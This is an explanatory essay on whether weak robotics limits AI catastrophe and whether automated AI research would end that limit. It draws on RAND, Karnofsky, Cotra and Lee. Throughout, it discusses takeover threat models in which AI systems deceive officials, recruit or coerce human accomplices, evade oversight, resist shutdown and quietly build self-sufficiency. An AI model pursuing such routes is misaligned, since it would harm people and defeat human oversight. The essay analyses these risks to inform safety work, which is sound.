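# Robotics as a Limit on AI Catastrophe, and Whether Automated AI Research Would Remove It

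## What does it mean to say that robotics limits AI catastrophe?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems act through screens and networks, by writing text and code, operating software and exchanging messages with people and other programs. Such a system can write a construction plan for a power station in seconds, but people or machines must still pour the concrete and lay the cables. AI systems themselves also depend on physical work. They run on chips made in factories, which need mines and an electricity grid, and people work at every stage.

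Robotics is the branch of engineering that tries to give machines this physical ability. Because present robots are not very capable, some researchers conclude that AI can do only limited harm. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, argues that AI systems today would mostly need people to cause physical harm, that the most dangerous acts require several people to cooperate, and that AI systems therefore remain "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". Others reply that many catastrophes need no robots, or that AI systems doing AI research would soon produce capable ones. This leaves two questions, which are whether and in what sense a shortage of capable robots limits what AI could do, and whether automated research would end the shortage.

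### Harm, survival and growth

People who say that robotics limits AI catastrophe may mean any of three things. The first is that an AI system would need robots to kill or overpower very large numbers of people. The second is that it would need robots to keep running afterwards, without the human workforce that maintains it now. The third is that it would need robots to expand by building more chips, data centres and power plants than human workers could. People often make these claims together, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

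A military planner might believe that conquest requires soldiers and that human soldiers would refuse to fight for an AI, and therefore that an AI would need robots to cause mass harm. The same planner may expect the victorious AI to put the defeated population to work in power stations and mines, so that it could survive and grow on human labour.

A biologist might argue that mass harm needs no robots, because an AI system could design a pathogen and trick people into releasing it. But if the people who run the grid died, the AI system would lose its electricity unless robots took over their jobs. The biologist could still argue that the AI system wouldn't need robots to multiply, at least at first. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, points out in a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could make their own code more efficient and so run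 more copies on the same hardware.

Someone could also accept only the claim about growth. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do the physical work that an AI dictates. An economist could agree that an AI system might use such people, without any robots, to seize power and keep its data centres running, and still hold that its industry could grow no faster than its supply of workers.

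Which claim matters depends on the outcome one fears. A catastrophe, in this debate, is an event that kills very many people or permanently removes human control over the future. Extinction is the extreme case, and a catastrophe can fall far short of it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humanity, whether or not people survive.

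The claim about harm applies to all of these outcomes. If it were true, weak robotics would protect people from both AI-caused mass death and violent takeover. A single convincing way for an AI to cause mass death by hiring or deceiving people is enough to refute the claim as a general rule.

The claim about survival mainly concerns extinction, and Cotra and Vermeer give different reasons for it. Cotra argues that AI systems would destroy themselves too if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient (able to maintain and copy themselves without people). This applies only to AI systems whose goals require them to keep running. Vermeer argues that some communities would isolate themselves during a species-ending pandemic, so an AI seeking extinction would have to keep operating to kill the survivors after society collapsed. This applies even to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives,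 provided that its first attack leaves survivors.

The sources differ on whether an AI takeover would require self-sufficiency. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* credits Cotra with the view that any durable takeover would. In her January post she is more cautious, and thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If so, the claim about survival offers much less reassurance about takeover than about extinction. The claim about growth matters more for takeover, because it bears on how much power an AI system, or the country that owns it, could accumulate. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world through an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of both.

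None of this requires humanoid robots, since an arm bolted to a workbench and a driverless truck are robots too. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* objects to the picture of humanoids replacing factory workers, and argues that machines can make more machines without "hordes of robots building more robots".

### How a robot picks up a cup

Suppose an arm of this kind has to pick up a cup from a table. Roboticists call this manipulation, which means grasping, moving, assembling or otherwise handling objects with a robot arm or hand. The arm's sensors include cameras that view the cup and table, gauges that measure how far each joint has turned and, in some hands, force or touch sensors. A program or neural network, called the policy, uses these readings to choose the next movement. It sends commands to electric motors, which turn the joints through gearboxes. The arm moves slightly, the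 sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats many times until the cup is in the air.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the formal version. The true state of the world, *s*, includes where the cup is, how much it weighs and how slippery it is, and the robot has no direct access to it. From its past readings and actions it forms a belief, *b*, which is a probability distribution over possible states. A policy, π, is a function from beliefs to actions, and the best policy is the one that maximises expected reward over time:

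π* = arg max E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ)) ]

Here R is the reward for taking a given action in a given state (for example, a point for every moment the cup is off the table), and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice, the belief is often a short list of numbers that software extracts from the camera images and joint readings.

The equation makes the problem look much easier than it is. A camera cannot measure a cup's weight, yet the fingers have to grip firmly enough to hold the cup without crushing it. If it begins to slip, the policy has to correct the grip at once, because even a correct estimate is useless if it arrives too late. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes the same point with a glass: an AI system may correctly explain how to pick one up and still be unable to judge its mass, grip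 it stably or notice that it is slipping. The paper adds that physical trials lack a reset that is both exact and easy. A programmer can restart a failed simulation from a saved state, but someone has to clean up the broken glass before a physical trial can be repeated.

A person watching a video of the arm cannot tell whether the policy or a hidden operator chose its movements. An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts without a person steering it. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, either to do a job or to record training data. For example, an operator might repeatedly guide the arm to the cup while a computer records the images and movements. Engineers can then train a policy to produce similar movements from similar images.

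A policy with that training may work on the original cup but fail on a mug with a thick handle, or on the same cup in a dim kitchen. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, and much current work aims at it. One approach is the robot foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs movements. RT-2, a VLA from 2023, combined pretraining on images and text with training on recorded robot demonstrations, so that what it learned from the images and text could help it act.

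Robots can practice in simulation without breaking anything, and modern simulators can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained or tested in simulation runs on a physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues measure this loss as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected total reward that the same policy π collects in each setting. They call it the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

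When a robot grips a cup, much of the mismatch between simulation and reality comes from contact. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a surface can stick, slip and stick again. To save computing time, a simulator may treat the contact as a few points. Training can then produce a grip that works only because of this simplification, so the robot succeeds in simulation but drops the real cup. Aljalbout and colleagues think the mismatch can't be removed entirely but doesn't have to be, because a policy that tolerates the differences can perform well in both simulation and reality. How far simulation can replace physical trials is therefore an empirical matter, and much of the second question depends on it.

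### From automated AI research to robots

If weak robots limit AI catastrophe, that limit lasts only as long as robots stay weak. People now improve robots at the pace of human research. With automated AI research, AI systems would do that kind of work, proposing the ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and reading the results. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra offers a test for full automation. AI research would count as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25 percent, a threshold she admits is arbitrary.

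Such a system would matter because it would work on its own successors. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the feedback loop. Automated researchers find a better training method, the method yields more capable researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find the next improvement sooner. But discoveries tend to become harder as the easy ones run out. If the gains from better researchers outweigh the growing difficulty, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI software on a fixed stock of computer hardware. This would still take experiments and training time, but it would not have to wait for new factories to be built.

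Feedback loops have longer delays outside software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from loops that run through chip design and chip production, and ranks them by delay. Software has the shortest delay because each round requires only training new models, and chip production has the longest because it requires new plants. Robots pose a similar problem because people or other machines must build and test them, so it is unclear whether a loop that runs inside computers would carry over to robotics.

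Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that very good AI would shorten the cycle of building and testing robots without eliminating it. A computer can test whether a new algorithm makes a better AI researcher, but testing whether one makes a better robot requires running a robot, which is slow and expensive. Automated researchers could reduce the number of physical trials by building better simulators. They could also suggest designs for artificial muscles or touch-sensitive skin, but a simulation is a poor substitute for testing how a material holds up after a month of hard use.

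One reader thought that essay focused on the wrong mechanism. People learn to steer an unfamiliar teleoperated robot fairly well within hours, the reader argued, so an AI system produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well. It could then pilot the robot directly, without a long programme of research into robot algorithms. Cotra similarly expects that the AI systems at the end of automated research would learn new skills, including robot operation, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Another reader agreed with the essay and quoted their own earlier piece, which said that however brilliant the programming, there would at first be too few robots, their hardware would be inadequate, and people would have to build the factories for better ones.

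In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree along the same line, over whether robots mainly lack good enough brains or good enough bodies. Cotra leans towards brains. Lee points to hands that fall short of human ones, high energy use, and parts that wear out and cost too much to repair. He has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and has found that they take longer than people expect. He still accepts that an AI system with willing human workers could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. Davidson and MacAskill, both researchers at Forethought, are more confident than either about what happens once machines can do the work. They argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, but their argument concerns robots and factories that already work well enough to build more of themselves.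 Lee's doubts are about how long it will take to get that far. That depends largely on whether brains or bodies are the harder part, because automated AI research works directly on the brains.

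## Which catastrophes could AI cause without robots?

An AI system without robots can carry out a physical task only through a person or a machine that already accepts commands over a network, such as a pump at a waterworks. Writers on AI risk mostly discuss four ways such a system could cause a catastrophe, and each requires different physical work.

| Route | Physical work | Who or what would do it |
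|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Obtaining supplies, laboratory work, releasing the pathogen | Scientists, technicians and couriers, some of them unaware of the purpose |
| Attack on infrastructure through networks | Almost none by the attacker | Equipment that already takes commands over a network |
| Manipulation of states or armies | Fighting, policing, launching weapons | Soldiers, police and weapons crews |
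| Gradual transfer of decisions to AI | The ordinary work of the economy | Employees doing their usual jobs |

People do most of this work, so the dispute is largely about whether an AI system could get them to do it and whether they would succeed.

### Borrowed hands

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could defeat humanity without robots in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He considers only whether an attack could succeed, not why AI systems might attack people. The AI systems he imagines are no smarter than people, but each can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and they cooperate against humanity.

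Their strength comes from numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies of it for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Its owner could use that to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He adapted both inputs from a forecasting report by Cotra, for a world in which such AI arrives around 2036, so the result is an illustration and not a prediction.

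These workers would have no bodies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks people would be right to worry about such an enemy. The AI systems could earn money from trading or inventions, then recruit human allies through deception, blackmail, or honest promises to treat them well after the takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the AI systems could run safe from shutdown. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might take a long time to notice. Karnofsky thinks even one AI system could begin this way with a few helpers if it broke into enough servers to copy itself.

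Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and his argument is more convincing about the beginning of a takeover than about the end. Renting a server is an ordinary task that thousands of people would do for a fee. But his list for the later stages includes factories, drones and manufacturing robots that build military equipment. He gives alternatives, such as a deal with a government or a biological weapon, but each would still require finding people to do something much worse than renting a server.

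Every accomplice who understands a plan can refuse, make a mistake or call the police. Suppose that each has a 90 percent chance of cooperating and keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 35 percent for a plan that needs ten people (0.9¹⁰) and 4 percent for one that needs thirty. The AI system could improve these odds by dividing the work into errands that look harmless, so that few people understand the whole plan. But then the people doing the errands would not know enough to notice that a step had gone wrong.

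### RAND's three scenarios

Vermeer led a RAND study that looked for such obstacles in detail. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove it using three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

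The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The team could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

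The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, but factories can make far stronger greenhouse gases, and a quantity smaller than the world's yearly plastic output could make the planet uninhabitable. The team accepted this as an extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Chemical workers already know how to run such factories, so a lack of robots is hardly the main obstacle. The AI system would have to hide a whole industry from international monitoring for years.

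The team drew four requirements from the three scenarios and concluded that an AI system lacking any one of them would fail to cause extinction. The system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and keep running without human maintainers. Robots matter most for the last requirement, which the next section covers. According to The Sociable's account of the report, making and spreading a pathogen would require "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". RAND's sceptics and Karnofsky therefore agree that human helpers could in principle substitute for robots.

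The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that raises awareness of extinction risks, objected that RAND had set too demanding a standard. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The reply argues that an AI system that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method it chose. A commenter answered that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that losing control would not make nuclear weapons deadlier. Another participant replied that a ruler can order some of its subjects to kill the rest.

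The reply is right that takeover needs far fewer deaths than extinction, but Rotterdam is a poor example of a takeover without robots. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb another city. An AI system with neither robots nor loyal soldiers could perhaps carry out one attack, but it would struggle to occupy a country afterwards.

### Persuading people and paying them

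Research on persuasion gives some idea of how well an AI system could recruit people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In their first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The most persuasive human group were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

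The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. In another experiment, which measured behaviour instead of opinion, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

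Giving money to a well-known charity is very different from joining a conspiracy. The participants had no reason to fear arrest, and none of the requests required them to keep a secret from their families. The averages are also a poor guide to the few people a recruiter would most want to find. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* notes several cases in which people came to believe that an AI system was sentient, formed an emotional bond with it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. An AI system that could talk to millions of people might need only a few like them.

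An AI could also pay people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (AI systems that use software to carry out tasks on their own) hire people for physical jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job postings that were public on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software and 204 through the ordinary web page. A person can write a script that uses the software channels, so the 99 postings do not prove that AI agents were hiring on their own initiative. The closest case is an account called "Clawdia", connected through the channel for AI agents, which offered an urgent delivery job, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind it.

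The median price was $25 per worker. Some postings were for dubious work, including opening fake accounts, impersonating other people and gathering information about places. The site's records labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every posting that came through the software channels, so workers couldn't reliably tell who was employing them. This supports the idea that an AI system could hire people without their knowing they work for an AI.

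Much less work took place than the postings suggest. People sent 50,953 applications, but the site marked only 37 postings as completed, and 35 of those recorded no filled places. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). In its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company has since claimed some real deployments, including a laundromat that an AI system manages. All this shows that willing workers are easy to find, but it is weaker evidence that an AI employer can supervise them through a long and difficult project. The authorities can also search an open marketplace for signs of misuse. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 postings with only one false alarm.

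### Engineered disease

A willing helper must also be competent. Biological work depends partly on skills that people usually learn by watching and practising, which is one reason to expect plans that look sound on paper to fail in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters on biological questions. The other half had only the internet.

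Only 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without it, so AI appeared to make no difference.

The trial could have missed a large effect, though, because both groups had so few successes. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

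Other measurements slightly favour AI. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy over repeated transfers), 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

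The pattern of failures suggests that poor manual skill was not the only problem. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on manual skill and a trained eye, but more than half of the participants without AI succeeded at it. Many more failed at assembling DNA, where the AI models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct such errors without any progress in robotics. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show techniques that written answers can only describe.

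A null result with models from mid-2025 can therefore show that help from models with high scores on written biology tests did not make most beginners capable laboratory workers at that time, but it cannot set a limit on what models from late 2026 would do. It also does not cover an AI system that recruits a trained biologist, because the trial tested only beginners, who were not allowed to ask anyone for help. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, the tasks were separate from one another, and the virus was of a kind not known to cause disease.

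Automated laboratories could take over some of the work. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines run the experiment, though staff typically still receive deliveries, restock supplies and repair the equipment. The machines handle standard containers in fixed positions, so they avoid most of the difficulties a robot would face in an unfamiliar kitchen. Laboratory automation could therefore advance a long way while general-purpose robots remained poor. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* leaves open how dangerous these laboratories are, but suggests that an AI system able to operate biological laboratories on its own might pose a catastrophic risk without any robot army. Hong and colleagues also warn against applying their results to AI that works with such equipment. However, the company that owns the machines receives each customer's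 instructions and can inspect and refuse them.

Weak robotics makes the disease route harder for an AI system and increases the risk of discovery, but it doesn't rule the route out, because scientists can already do all the physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply quotes RAND's report as finding it plausible that various human actors could one day carry out an attack with a novel pathogen. If people could do this for their own reasons, a few of them could do it for an AI system.

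### Networks, weapons and armies

A cyberattack needs the least physical help. Computers already control much of the equipment in power grids and water systems, so an intruder who takes over the software can shut that equipment down or make it damage itself. To restore service, crews must travel to the site, replace broken parts and run some of the system manually, and an AI system without robots can't physically stop them. Whether the attack becomes a catastrophe depends largely on whether it does more damage than the crews can repair before food, water and medicine run out.

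Evidence on whether AI agents could do that much damage is thin. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise assumed the attack, so it isn't evidence that one is feasible. One practical difficulty was that participants needed to establish who was responsible before they could decide on an international response. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against another country.

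Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems unable to make humanity lose control. They would first have to get better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these are software abilities that better robots would do little to improve. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the feared behaviour, so systems may be gaining some of these abilities.

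Nuclear weapons offer a more direct path to mass death, because states have already built the missiles and trained the crews. The RAND study considered three ways AI could contribute to their use. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, for example with false technical data about an incoming attack. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply notes that the study treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and dismisses them as extinction threats mainly because some people would survive a nuclear winter. A war that killed billions of people would still be a catastrophe. Procedures, isolated computers and sceptical officers might prevent such a war, and none of these safeguards depends on robotics.

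Lasting control by force is much harder to achieve without robots. An AI system could try to rule through people who obey it, as human dictators always have. It might win over a general or a president, or forge orders that appear to come from one. Karnofsky suggests that it could use threats to make political leaders cooperate. But soldiers and police officers talk to each other, and an army might stop following orders if it discovered that they came from an AI system. The AI system would have to keep up the deception or keep its supporters loyal for as long as it ruled.

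### When people hand over the decisions

An AI system might also gain control without attacking anyone. In the scenario Karnofsky regards as the default, companies adopt AI because it is profitable, and AI systems gradually take part in more high-level decisions. People still do the physical work, but their instructions increasingly come from software. Managers have ordinary business reasons for delegating each decision, so no step requires a secret accomplice.

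The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh studies a related process that she calls accumulative risk. According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, she describes many smaller AI-related harms that weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. This process would not require robots. She sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than a sudden, decisive catastrophe, but says the hypothesis needs further support.

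Such a loss of control might not be permanent. As long as people run the power stations, they can in principle stop obeying the software and take decisions back. They might not want to if the software runs things well, and after some decades few of them might know how to manage without it. Even so, being able to strike gives workers power over their rulers, which they would lose if robots replaced them.

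Weak robotics therefore protects people best against an AI system that tries to hold territory openly against resistance or must hunt down the survivors of its first attack. It offers some protection against engineered disease because a plot needs skilled accomplices. That protection will shrink if AI becomes a better laboratory instructor or laboratories automate further. Weak robotics does very little to prevent a cyberattack, a nuclear war that begins with a deception, or a society willingly handing its decisions to AI.

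## Could AI systems keep running without people?

According to The Sociable, one of the RAND team's four requirements for AI-caused extinction is the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Ajeya Cotra has turned a similar ability into a milestone that people can forecast. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. This population includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

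An AI system could therefore be clever enough to sustain itself without yet doing so. If people were still building and repairing the power stations when they died, a system that knew how to do this work might have no robots in place to do it. Cotra thinks any gap between ability and use would be short. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology works.

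### What the machines would have to do

The most urgent need is electricity, because a data centre runs only as long as its power supply and cooling do. Both depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and air-conditioning technicians, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Even with these people at work, more than 45 percent of US infrastructure is in poor or mediocre condition, according to the same commentary. Robots would have to take over this maintenance, often on equipment designed for human hands, and also repair one another.

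New chips are less urgent, because the old ones would last for some years. When those wore out, or when the AI systems could no longer grow by making their software more efficient, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which print the patterns using light. They would also have to build data centers and power stations for the finished chips. The machines used at each stage come from other factories, which have suppliers of their own.

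To keep running indefinitely, the AI systems would also have to find new sources of energy and raw materials as they used up the easy ones. They might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know now.

An AI system planning an attack would not need all of this from the start. With a hydroelectric dam, a stock of spare chips and some capable robots, it might last for years without a chip factory and use the time to build one. Cotra similarly writes that AI systems caught without enough robots might struggle to build them quickly, but might also find a creative solution. To survive, the systems would have to build what they lacked before their existing equipment broke down.

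### Would an AI system spare people because it needs them?

AI systems today are nowhere near able to keep running without people, so Cotra argues that a system that killed everyone now would also destroy itself. A system that understood this, and had to keep running to reach its goals, would wait until it was self-sufficient.

The argument doesn't apply to a system whose goal would be complete once some event had happened, or to one that, like some human attackers, didn't care what came afterwards. Such a system could still kill billions of people, although Vermeer's point about isolated survivors suggests that it would have difficulty killing everyone before the power failed.

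Even an AI system that was trying to survive might misjudge how much it needed people. Much of what power station workers know isn't written in any manual, so a system that had read every manual might wrongly conclude that its robots could do the work. If it killed people on that basis, its own shutdown some weeks later would come too late to save them. Nobody has yet worked out how many people AI systems depend on, so it would be risky to rely on an AI system to get the answer right.

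An AI system that needed human workers might still not need most people. If 8 million workers were enough, it could let the rest of humanity, about 99.9 percent, die. It could use threats to keep the workers working, or deceive them about what they were working for. Cotra notes that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

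Finally, the AI system might take control without killing anyone, and keep people at work while it built their replacements. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that it would have no reason to hurry, since people who had lost control would probably never regain it. The self-destruction argument is therefore a good reason to think that a competent AI system that values its survival won't try to kill everyone soon, but it doesn't show that people would be safe under such a system's rule, because the system would no longer need them once it had built their replacements.

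### Ten years or fifty

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon it would run out. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in her January post that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

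Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate software work and physical industry in parallel, and that AI systems will become much more intelligent in general. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she describes how the last steps might go. Probably in the early 2030s, AI systems would outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. They could then use human labour to build robots. Maybe within a year or two, the robots would be running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials. She is very unsure how hard this would be.

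Lee thinks present robot bodies are nowhere near good enough, and that even after a good prototype existed, it would take ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots. But he and Cotra would disagree even if they agreed about robot hardware, because Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run the factories.

He asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might well take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have learned details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. This is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down.

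Cotra has two replies. Companies might already have trained AI systems to do these jobs, because it would be profitable. Or AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

In Lee's example, the workers vanish overnight, before AI systems have learned their jobs, so it is a strong argument against an AI killing everyone early. It is a weaker argument against Cotra's forecast, in which AI systems would learn the jobs from the workers while they were still there. Whether AI systems would get that training depends partly on whether anyone would pay for it.

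Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that the incentive to automate would be strong at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for the leading AI developers. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff would save wages but might not make the factory any faster. He supposed that most routine tasks there were already automated, and that people were still needed because someone with very specific knowledge has to be on the night shift when a machine breaks. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories. TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects, and robots with the right skills would remove one obstacle to expansion. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but thought the real obstacle might be that the Taiwanese experts' knowledge is hard to pass on.

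Collier also asked about the thousands of components from further up the supply chain. A company that makes one valve for one kind of pump has little reason to train a robot to do its work, but the chip factory may stop without the valve. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would learn such jobs together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays from the same broad training. That is plausible, but her forecast then depends on robots with very general skills, because automating the most valuable jobs one at a time would leave too many others undone.

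Lee expects automation to stop short in this way. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the factory floor or unloading a driverless truck. The remaining tasks would be scattered across the economy. People would still climb telephone poles to replace cables, and a mine in Chile would still need someone on site to do what its machines couldn't.

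This is mainly an argument about cost. An ordinary employer won't buy an expensive robot for ten minutes of awkward work a day when a person will do it cheaply. An AI system trying to become independent of people might buy one anyway. But the purchase would look odd in the accounts, and Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI system is taking steps towards self-sufficiency.

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would expect an earlier one if the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly, even if their hands remained clumsy, because people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example by adding bigger knobs. He treats humanoids as the main warning sign because they could take over the last 1 percent of many jobs. For Cotra, any machine that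 took over part of the work of making and powering chips would be a warning sign.

### How many people are still needed

AI systems might be able to keep running with far fewer people long before they could run with none. Cotra would like someone to map the whole process of producing AI, from mines to data centres, and record which tasks people do and which machines do. One could then estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track the number over time. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people.

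Lee gives the same figure for a different case, the imagined society of workers with cameras and earpieces. He later says he doesn't know whether a full count would come to millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra asks whether millions of robots might one day need only a few thousand human helpers. Lee says no, because the leftover tasks are too widely spread.

A rough calculation shows why the spread matters. Suppose that AI systems need 30 million people today, and that robots take over 99 percent of all the work. If one group of people could do everything that remained, 300,000 would be enough. But a person who frees a jammed conveyor in Chile can't splice a cable in Ohio an hour later. If the leftover tasks arose at 200,000 sites and each site needed somebody present day and night, covering them with 40-hour weeks would take

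200,000 × (168 / 40) = 840,000 people.

Even if distance were no problem, robots would have to do 99.99 percent of the work before 3,000 people could do the rest. The inputs are only illustrative, but they show that very highly automated work can still need a large human workforce.

An AI system that depends on tens of millions of workers has to govern something like a country. The workers need food, housing and doctors. They live in many places under different governments, and they talk to each other. A plan to seize power or kill most of humanity would therefore be hard to hide from them, and they could strike if they found out.

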